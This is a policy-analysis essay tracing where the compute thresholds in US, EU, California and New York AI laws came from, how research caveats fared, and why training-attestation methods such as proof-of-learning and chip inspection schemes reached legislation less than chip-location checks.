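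Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which is almost four times the European Union's threshold of 10^25 but 38 percent of the American threshold of 10^26. Meta would have needed about 41 trillion tokens to reach the American threshold with a model of that size.

Another method is to multiply the speed of the chips by the time they run. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations. At that rate, 10,000 A100s would need about a year to reach 10^26 operations.

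A developer can do either calculation before training starts, and *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) gives this kind of convenience as the main reason that laws use compute. Convenience is a reason to count operations, but it doesn't explain why the threshold should be 10^26.

### A stopgap that lasted

The figure of 10^26 operations appeared in *Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 preprint by Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI and 23 co-authors. In an appendix on legal definitions, they wrote that a simple rule could cover any general-purpose model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, and gave this figure as an example. The co-authors included Fist, Shavit and Sara Hooker. A year later, Hooker wrote the best-known critique of compute thresholds. The preprint said that not all its authors endorsed every claim, so she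 may never have agreed with the number.

Executive Order 14110 required the Secretary of Commerce to decide which models companies had to report, and to update the criteria regularly. Until the secretary did so, the threshold was 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The order cited no research for either figure. Its drafters may have taken 10^26 from the preprint, but they could also have chosen it independently, since it was the next power of ten above the training compute of the largest models then known.

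The Commerce Department never replaced the interim threshold. In September 2024, its Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a detailed reporting rule that kept the threshold at 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked the executive order before the rule became final.

European negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, less than six weeks after Biden signed his executive order. They set the act's compute threshold at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the order's. According to the act's preamble, training compute is one way to approximate what a model can do. The preamble doesn't cite a study or give a reason for choosing that figure.

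| Text | Role of the number | Reason given for that number | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Frontier AI Regulation*, July 2023 | 10^26 as an example | None beyond a general link between compute and capability | Preprint |
| Executive Order 14110, Oct. 2023 | 10^26 triggers reports to the government | None | Revoked Jan. 2025 |
| EU AI Act, agreed Dec. 2023 | 10^25 creates a presumption of "systemic risk" | None beyond a general link between compute and capability | Duties began Aug. 2025 |
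| California SB 1047, 2024 | 10^26, plus a cost above $100 million, triggers safety duties | None; same wording as the order | Vetoed Sept. 2024 |
| California SB 53, 2025 | 10^26 triggers transparency duties | None; same wording as the order | In force since Jan. 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, signed Dec. 2025 | 10^26 triggers transparency duties | Alignment with California | Takes effect Jan. 2027 |

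The clearest evidence of copying is a twelve-word phrase in the order, which applied to models trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". SB 1047 used the same words and, according to the National Law Review, so does SB 53. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act, she said it built on California's framework and created a unified benchmark. The threshold therefore outlasted the order that had made it law, and New York could cite California as its authority.

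Heim and Koessler offer the best rationale for both numbers. In mid-2024 the most advanced models had used between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. The European number covered those models, while the American one was meant for the next generation, whose abilities nobody had yet seen. That is a sensible way to choose a threshold, but it ties the number to mid-2024 and so doesn't justify using 10^26 in a law that takes effect in 2027.

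### The research that came later

Three works from 2024 shaped the debate. In February, Girish Sastry and 18 co-authors, including Heim and Anderljung, published *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that governments can control computing power more easily than data or algorithms, because large groups of chips are hard to hide, sellers can refuse to supply chips, anyone can count them, and very few companies make them. They also warned that badly designed controls could harm privacy and concentrate power. They advised governments to leave small-scale computing alone and to review any controls periodically.

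Heim and Koessler's paper, which followed in May, makes the fullest case for thresholds but also calls training compute a "very crude proxy for risk". More compute tends to lower a model's loss (a measure of its prediction errors), lower loss tends to mean more capability, and more capability tends to mean more risk. None of these three links is exact, and the errors add up. If each link had a correlation of 0.8 and depended only on the one before, the correlation between compute and risk would be about 0.5.

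They therefore wanted regulators to use a threshold only as a first filter. A company that crossed it would have to notify the government and test its model, and the test results would then determine what safety measures were needed. They also proposed that cruder metrics should trigger lighter duties.

Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, published *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* in July. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, because better data and methods let small models overtake larger ones. She concluded that thresholds, as governments were using them, were likely to fail. Heim and Koessler, responding to an early version of her argument, wrote that it "lacks nuance" about what thresholds are for and misdescribes the laws that use them. But they also cite her to support their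 own statement that compute is a crude proxy.

The two sides disagree mainly about how accurate a first filter has to be. If a threshold covers a harmless model, the developer has to write a report and run some tests, which is a small burden for a large company, but if it misses a dangerous model, nobody has to examine that model further. Heim and Koessler's defense is therefore stronger against the complaint that a threshold covers too much than against the complaint that it covers too little.

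The case for thresholds sounded more settled in public. In KSL's *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous*, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which had campaigned for SB 1047, says that the count of operations is "by general consensus" the best measure available. He softens this with "sort of", but Hooker's critique shows that the consensus was not general. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* opens by noting that scholars, AI companies and governments have all supported the idea. The governments' support helps show whether the policy is practical, but it isn't further evidence that compute predicts danger.

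### Which caveats reached the laws?

The caveat that made it into the most official texts is that the compute threshold will need to change. The executive order let the Secretary of Commerce change it. The AI Act requires the European Commission to amend its threshold when necessary to keep up with technology. SB 1047 would have let a state agency set a new one from 2027.

An early version of California's SB 53 let the state's attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer. According to a legislative committee's analysis, *sb53 apcp analysis september 2025* (2025), the drafters removed that power to address opponents' concerns. Instead, the Department of Technology makes yearly recommendations, and only the legislature can act on them.

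The instructions for that yearly review closely resemble Heim and Koessler's list of the advantages of compute, which they praised as easy to measure, possible to estimate before training, and verifiable by outsiders. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the department must consider whether developers can tell before training if the law covers them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Heim and Koessler's list therefore probably influenced the instructions, though other advisers could have suggested the same criteria.

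The statute, as published by Counsel Stack, also directs the department to take account of scientific literature and "widely accepted national and international standards". Relying on those standards could become circular. California took its 10^26 threshold from a federal order that is no longer in force, and New York aligned its law with California's, so New York's law would not give a reviewer independent support for California's choice.

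The European text stays closer to the idea of the threshold as a first filter. A company whose model crosses 10^25 can argue that the model doesn't pose a systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing one based on other criteria, such as its training data and number of users. SB 53 provides for neither. The committee analysis lists the exclusion of models below the threshold among the changes that narrowed the bill.

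As introduced, SB 1047 guarded against this problem by also covering any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. A model that needed less compute because of better training methods would still have been covered. The drafters later replaced that clause with the $100 million cost test, which narrowed the bill's coverage. Heim and Koessler estimated that a run of 10^26 operations cost about $70 million at 2024 prices, so such a model would already have been exempt. As computing got cheaper, even larger runs would have fallen below $100 million.

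Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which he said could give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed SB 53, which used the same compute threshold. The trade-off that Heim and Koessler proposed helps reconcile the two decisions. SB 1047 attached demanding safety duties and possible lawsuits to a crude measure, while SB 53, according to an analysis by the California Assembly, "simply requires developers to explain" whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. SB 53 also reserves its main duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. That fits the advice of Newsom's expert group, which had recommended combining compute with other measures for most purposes. In *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, Scott Wiener, the bill's sponsor, credits that group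 for the new provisions.

The AI Act also requires the Commission to consider "increased hardware efficiency" when it updates the threshold, probably because of a misunderstanding. Heim and Koessler point out that better chips make 10^25 operations cheaper without making the resulting model more capable. More companies can then cross the threshold, but a model trained with that much compute is no riskier than before.

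### Frontier models below the threshold

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. Kaplan (2026) was responding in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist that companies set common limits based partly on loss. In 2020, Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who is now also at Anthropic, led the research that popularized the formula above and showed that loss falls smoothly as compute grows. Heim and Koessler cite that research as evidence for using thresholds.

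Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), 凤凰网's detailed Chinese account of the article, reports his view that a developer might in future stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10^26. He added that compute remains perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies also need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

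The threshold could go out of date quickly. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance was halving about every eight months. At that rate, the requirement would have fallen by a factor of about 25 in the 37 months between the executive order and Kaplan's article. A capability that took 10^26 operations in October 2023 would now take about 4 × 10^24, which is below even the European threshold. The estimate was very uncertain, but even a much slower rate would have lowered the requirement severalfold.

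Kaplan didn't say which models were under the threshold, and his statement supports a policy that Anthropic already favored. According to 凤凰网, the company has argued since June that the threshold for large developers should drop to 10^25. But a lower threshold would bind Anthropic too, and the company has little to gain by falsely claiming that a safety law doesn't cover many of its products.

Within a day, backslashN (2026) had changed the claim, writing in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong that Anthropic's "frontier models, for the most part" used no more than 10^26 operations. A commenter pointed out that the original statement was about most Claude models released this year, including *some* at the frontier, so the largest ones could still have used more. The commenter named Mythos and Fable as possible examples.

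Under SB 53, a company is a "frontier developer" if it has trained, or started to train, even one model above the threshold. If Anthropic has done so, it must publish a safety framework. But it must publish a transparency report only for each new frontier model, and a Claude model below 10^26 doesn't legally count as one. The law wouldn't apply at all to a competitor that kept every training run below the threshold, however capable its models were.

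The disclosure bears out Hooker's warning that a fixed number would go out of date, and Heim and Koessler's advice to keep updating it. Heim and Koessler were less accurate about the later stages of training. They recommended counting only pre-training, the first and longest stage, because the fine-tuning that followed usually added about 1 percent to the compute. The AI Act's preamble had already included fine-tuning and synthetic data, a choice they criticized as lacking an empirical basis. SB 53 also counts later training.

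The legislators' broader definition has held up better, because reinforcement learning now accounts for much of the progress. In Kaplan's figures, as reported by 凤凰网, OpenAI's o3 scores 149 on a combined index of capabilities and GPT-4.5 scores 137, although GPT-4.5 had the lower loss after pre-training. But counting all training compute doesn't fix the problem with the 10^26 threshold. According to backslashN, McCandlish clarified that Anthropic's totals already include reinforcement learning.

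### Have legislators responded?

Kaplan's article is too recent for any legislature to have acted on it, but the argument over a lower number had already reached Washington. In October, CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) reported that Anthropic was circulating a draft federal law that would let the government block a model that posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. SB 53 uses the same two figures to define a catastrophic risk, so they seem to be moving from one law into proposals for the next, as 10^26 did.

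The draft bill sets its compute threshold at 10^25 operations. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), the investor David Sacks objected that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He would have a point if compute were the only test. Heim and Koessler put the price of a run of that size at about $7 million in 2024, and cite an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys doubles roughly every two years. A revenue test like California's would exempt most start-ups without exempting the largest companies.

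Safety advocates attacked the draft from the other side, saying it would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic agreed to revise the draft.

California has the earliest formal opportunity to reconsider 10^26. The Department of Technology's first recommendations are due on January 1, 2027, according to the state's list of required reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. The department could recommend a lower number or suggest testing what models can do. Heim and Koessler rejected capability tests as a first filter in 2024 because companies can't run them before training and might deliberately underperform on them. Kaplan now favors tracking capabilities alongside loss. He argues that a company can worsen its loss figures with almost no downside,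 whereas making a model perform worse would drive customers away. His argument addresses the concern about cheating more than the one about timing, since a developer would still not learn whether the law applied until it had built the model.

### Tracking clusters and chips

The executive order also required anyone who had a large enough computing cluster, a group of connected chips in one data center, to report its location and total computing power. The threshold was 10^20 operations a second, about the combined speed of 100,000 H100 chips. At full speed, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in less than 12 days. The order gave no source for this threshold or for the one it set for models.

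SB 1047 defined a cluster by the same speed. A draft of the bill, *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), would also have required cluster operators to assess whether a customer renting enough computing power to train a covered model intended to deploy one on the cluster. Heim and Janet Egan had proposed similar customer checks in October 2023, borrowing the idea from banking, and the executive order had planned a version for foreign customers. SB 53 dropped this duty but kept the 10^26 threshold, even though the duty had a clearer source in research.

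Sastry and colleagues also proposed a chip registry, like the one Brass and Aarne recommended. An undated memo to the Commerce Department, *Policy Actions For Reliable And Robust AI Compute Governance*, recommends that manufacturers register new chips and that owners report transfers. It links to the IAPS research and an evaluation of registries by the research group Convergence Analysis.

The memo also shows how easily the different numbers get confused. It criticizes "training compute thresholds" as easy to evade by spreading work across clusters, but its example is an export-control limit on the performance of a single chip. Spreading a training run across more chips doesn't reduce the total operations, so the criticism doesn't apply to a threshold of 10^26 operations. The memo links to Heim and Koessler's paper, which explains the difference between total operations and a chip's speed.

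Newer proposals would count all the computing a company does. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI companies log every job on their chips and publish the share of their computing that goes to making models more capable. In their example, a company that agreed to slow down would cut that share from 66 percent to 20 percent. Counting all computing would cover the experiments and synthetic data that Kaplan described, which a limit on single training runs can miss. But companies would be reporting on themselves, and Dean and Larsen concede that the basic version is not robust enough to verify a slowdown. They estimate that stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried to cheat.

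## Why has training attestation travelled less far?

Training attestation got only as far as a brief mention in the Chip Security Act. The May 2025 version required location verification within 180 days, but it only required the Commerce Department to assess "workload verification methods". That phrase was no longer in the bill by August.

Yonadav Shavit published the main proposal for training attestation fourteen months before Brass and Aarne's report on location verification. He thanked Fist and Heim for feedback, as Brass and Aarne later did. Training attestation is the less mature technology, but the aims of the bill's sponsors better explain why it has travelled less far. They wanted to keep chips out of China, and proof of how someone trained a model does little to show where the chips are.

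### Inspecting chips for traces of training

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) asked how a government could check that a company or another country was obeying a limit on large training runs. (Chinchilla is a language model from DeepMind.) A data center training a dangerous model looks the same from outside as one training a harmless model. Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem, because the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material.

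During training, each chip holds some of the model's weights, or parameters. At random moments, the chip's firmware would copy these weights and compute a hash, a short code that comes out differently if the weights are altered. The developer would keep the copy, and the chip would store the hash for inspectors. The timing has to be random because an owner who knew the schedule could swap in harmless weights just beforehand.

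The developer would also keep a transcript of every training run, with the data in the order it was used, the settings, and versions of the model saved along the way. For each hash that inspectors found, the developer would declare the matching transcript. The two sides would load it onto a disconnected computing cluster that both trusted, repeat parts of the training, and check whether the result fit the snapshot. Programs on the cluster could then check the transcript against the rules without showing the inspectors any data.

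Someone with unlimited access to a chip can defeat its security features, but would probably leave physical damage. Inspectors would therefore examine a random sample of chips, which they would choose from a register of who owned each one. If a secret run uses a share q of an owner's chips, and each of those chips has a probability w of having saved a snapshot, the chance of catching the run with s inspections is

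P = 1 − (1 − q × w)^s

Suppose the limit is 1.27 × 10^26 operations, and a developer with 100,000 H100 chips exceeds it by secretly performing another 1.27 × 10^26 over 30 days. That takes about 49,000 chips, so q is 0.49. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, w is 0.95, and inspecting four chips that month would catch the run about 92 percent of the time. Smaller runs are much harder to find. If the limit were the amount of computation used to train GPT-3, a model from 2020, the same developer could break the rule with about 120 chips, and inspectors would have to examine some 2,000 chips a month.

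Shavit said the paper was not a "comprehensive shovel-ready solution" and that its guarantees might have to shrink if its open problems proved unsolvable. The most serious problem was that nobody had a reliable way to detect a forged transcript, and a developer with enough at stake might spend more on the forgery than on the training. The firmware also couldn't distinguish training from other heavy computing, such as climate modeling, so some chips would have to be exempt. Hundreds of thousands of chips already sold might lack the necessary security features. Making developers commit to their data in advance would make forgery harder, but Shavit didn't see how to do that for online reinforcement learning, where the data doesn't exist until the model starts acting.

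### A method its own inventors helped to break

Shavit's approach to checking transcripts started from a method called proof-of-learning. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues designed it in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) to settle who owned a stolen model and to check training that a company had outsourced to other people's computers. A thief might have the finished model but not the record of how it was trained.

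Each training step changes the weights slightly:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

The gradient measures how the model's error changes with each weight, and the learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. A verifier takes one saved version of the model, repeats the next steps with the declared data, and compares the result with the next saved version. The two never match exactly because the chips introduce tiny random differences, so the verifier accepts any difference within a set tolerance. To save money, the verifier repeats only some of the steps. Jia and colleagues concluded that forging a record takes at least as much work as training.

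That conclusion stood for five months, until Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021) reported in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* that they could generate valid proofs with much less work. A year later, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) found in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* that these attacks either didn't reproduce or were easy to block by changing the verifier's settings. But they also devised attacks that took less work and succeeded across different settings. The eight-person team, which included all seven inventors of proof-of-learning, concluded that nobody could build a provably robust version "without further understanding of optimization in deep learning".

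Part of the difficulty is deciding how much mismatch proof-of-learning should tolerate when checking a training record. A tolerance loose enough to accept all honest records may also let forgeries through, and tightening it causes some honest records to fail. Location verification involves a similar choice, but it can rely on a physical limit, the speed of light, and proof-of-learning has no equivalent.

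Later researchers acknowledged these problems. Shavit and *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* both cite the two refutations. *Open Problems* also says "there is no mechanism" for developers to prove how much computation they used, and lists forgery-resistant versions as work still to do. *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (2023) calls research on proving what data went into a model "nascent", and adds that developers typically make general claims that nobody can verify.

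*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) comes closer to losing a caveat. It proposes a public trust that would supply training data and use proof-of-learning to check that a developer hadn't also trained on other data. It warns that a developer might submit a fake proof and advises the trust to design its checks to catch one. Seven months earlier, Fang and colleagues had concluded that a provably robust design would have to wait for better theory. The proposal also uses proof-of-learning against a different opponent. The method's inventors wanted to stop an outsider who lacked the training record, whereas a developer hiding some of its data has the whole record and can use it to construct the fake. Shavit, writing in the same month as the proposal, explained this difference and treated the developer's case as a harder problem.

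### Tests on small models, designs for large ones

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud soon attempted part of that harder problem. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) proposed "proof-of-training-data", and it too cited both refutations. The method requires a developer to derive the model's starting weights and the order of its data from a hash of the dataset. Changing one item later would scramble the whole order, which makes it very hard to invent a second dataset that fits the same run.

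They also found a way to spot fake checkpoints, the saved versions of the model. A model does better on data it has just been trained on than on similar data that the developer held back, and this advantage fades as training continues. If a developer says the model was trained on certain documents just before a checkpoint, the advantage on those documents should be largest at that checkpoint. If something looks wrong, the verifier can repeat that stretch of training.

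These tests take about 1.3 percent as much computing as the original training if the verifier samples 1 percent of the data. Repeating suspicious stretches of training takes more, so a later author who gave 1.3 percent as the total for verification would understate it. The methods dealt with every attack in the earlier literature that worked at scale, but Choi and colleagues described them as "not provably robust" and "an opening proposal".

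Their main experiments used a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters and 8.8 billion tokens. By the usual formula, training it took about 6.5 × 10^18 operations, about 15 million times fewer than the 10^26 threshold in American law. The memorization effect grew stronger in larger models, which is encouraging. But the tests can miss small additions of data, so they can't yet detect copyright violations or a hidden backdoor. They also require the developer to hand over its data and weights, and they don't apply to reinforcement learning, which has become much more important since 2023.

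Some researchers have since tried to account for all of a data center's computing instead of proving one run at a time. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes hardware that issues a receipt for each job. A developer could show that it had not trained a model above some threshold by producing receipts for permitted jobs that added up to the data center's full capacity.

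Even an honest developer's declared computation may not match the amount its chips performed. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. In an example from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a run declared as 10^25 operations might therefore have used 1.5 × 10^25. A dishonest developer could give the same explanation to hide a secret job half the size of the declared one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds that a cluster's owner could disguise real training data or models as harmless inputs and outputs.

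*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, an Oxford paper by Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), describes a device that would sit on every cable between a data center and the outside world and hash all the traffic. An auditor could later pick a hash and demand that the developer send the original data to a secure facility for checking. The device would also overwrite the spare fields in each message and adjust when each message is sent, since an owner could use either to smuggle out results. Optical splitters would let the owner watch the line to the auditor and confirm that it carried only hashes, so neither side would have to trust the other's processor.

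Cankaya and colleagues have designed a demonstration device but not built it. They expect it to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. The device would only collect evidence. They left three other tasks to further research: repeating the computations, deciding whether those computations broke a rule, and finding chips the owner never declared.

Two software projects look more finished, but they use "attestation" in a weaker sense. *AIBoMGen* (2026) presents a prototype platform that trains a model and signs a record of the job. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes signed claims about a model's data, code and hardware, which a hash ties to the exact model file. These tools can expose someone who swaps or alters a file after its release. But a signature only identifies who made a claim, which could still be false, and a record from one platform can't rule out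 training elsewhere. Citing either project as evidence that a government can already verify AI training would therefore misstate what it shows, even though both projects use the word "attestation" correctly.

### How the bill lost its workload clause

The May 2025 bill required the Secretary of Commerce to examine the "feasibility, reliability, and effectiveness" of possible later additions, including methods of workload verification, a term it did not define. The clause ordered only a study, but the study could have led to a mandate.

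The July 2025 draft is a marked-up revision, and its renumbering suggests that the drafters struck the item. The August text is a clean copy without it, and the June 2026 amendment doesn't restore it. The Secretary could still study workload verification under a clause that covers "any other method" suitable for preventing unauthorized use of chips. The June text mentions "periodic attestations", but these are statements that a company can account for all its chips.

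Other edits from the summer of 2025 may explain why training attestation has travelled less far. One original aim of the study was to stop the "unauthorized use, access, or exploitation" of chips. The drafters narrowed that aim to "diversion", in which chips end up in the wrong place or with the wrong owner. They also cut a second item from the list, on ways to change how illegally acquired chips function. Location verification still serves the narrower aim, but workload verification would show what an owner does with a chip, wherever it is, and so belongs to the removed aim of stopping unauthorized use.

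The edits are also consistent with pressure from chip companies, whose customers may not want anyone to inspect their computing. The July draft also added the clause about kill switches, so the drafters were trying to make the bill less intrusive. They didn't record a reason for any of these changes.

### Immaturity, caveats and demand

Claims about locating chips grew more confident as they moved toward Congress. Claims about training were confident at first, then weakened, and have only partly recovered. The grades below apply to the quoted wording, which covers several related techniques.

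| Date | Document | Wording | Claim strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | Jia and colleagues | A forger "needs to perform at least as much work" as training takes | Feasible |
| Aug. 2022 | Fang and colleagues | "not robust to adversaries" | Possible |
| March 2023 | Shavit | "a set of open problems" | Possible |
| July 2023 | Choi and colleagues | "not provably robust" | Feasible with open problems |
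| Nov. 2023 | *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* | "nascent" | Possible |
| July 2024 | *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* | "there is no mechanism" | Possible |
| June 2025 | *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | "Medium" feasibility | Feasible with open problems |
| April 2026 | Cankaya and colleagues | A demonstration device would take "a few months" | Feasible with open problems |

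Technical readiness seems a weak explanation. Nvidia has built software that estimates where its chips are, while Choi and colleagues tested their proofs on models far smaller than today's. But Nvidia's software became public seven months after the bill was introduced, so the sponsors couldn't have relied on it when they chose to require one technique and study the other. Expert ratings from that time were also not far apart. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rated the feasibility of timing-based tracking as high and that of compute accounting as medium, yet expected compute accounting to be ready within a year and timing-based tracking in two to four years.

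Workload verification is immature, so it makes sense to study it before requiring it, as the May bill did, but its immaturity is a poor reason to cancel the study.

The caveats about training were perhaps harder to leave out, probably in part because they were easier to find. Anyone who looks up proof-of-learning soon finds a paper by its inventors with "More Broken Than You Think" in the title, whereas Brass and Aarne's doubts were spread over thirty-six pages after a confident summary.

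But the training research also contained numbers that a campaigner could have used. Shavit estimated that monitoring every training run in the world of 10^25 operations or more would take about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. Like Brass and Aarne's server prices, the estimate is in a footnote. It assumes that there are ten million chips, that each inspector can check 1,000 a year, and that all the open problems have been solved. A campaigner could have left out those assumptions as easily as the words "extremely tentative".

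The comparison between fields is also less clear than it looks, because researchers kept their caveats about location too. Those caveats mostly disappeared in papers that advocates wrote to get a bill passed. Training attestation had no comparable campaign, so its caveats may have survived because few people had a reason to remove them.

Demand is the remaining explanation, and it fits the evidence best. Congress had concrete cases of smuggling, with defendants, shipments and dollar amounts. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported that the bill had "gained new urgency" from an indictment the week before. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said in its *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that Americans needed confidence that exported chips "don't end up in the hands of the Chinese military".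 A location check addresses that worry directly. Training attestation is mainly useful for enforcing limits on training, and Cankaya and colleagues present their device as preparation for "potential international agreements".

One part of Shavit's scheme, the register of chip owners, did get into the bill in a similar form. A register helps catch smugglers even if no one can verify training. It is also the simplest part of the scheme, so its inclusion fits the immaturity explanation too, but it shows that the preprint's ideas could reach a bill when they served the bill's purpose.

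Demand for the rest could grow quickly if governments began to negotiate limits. In a 2025 interview that Cankaya and colleagues quote, Vice President JD Vance was asked about pausing dangerous AI development and said he didn't know, partly because China might not pause too. Shavit designed the inspections to settle that kind of doubt.
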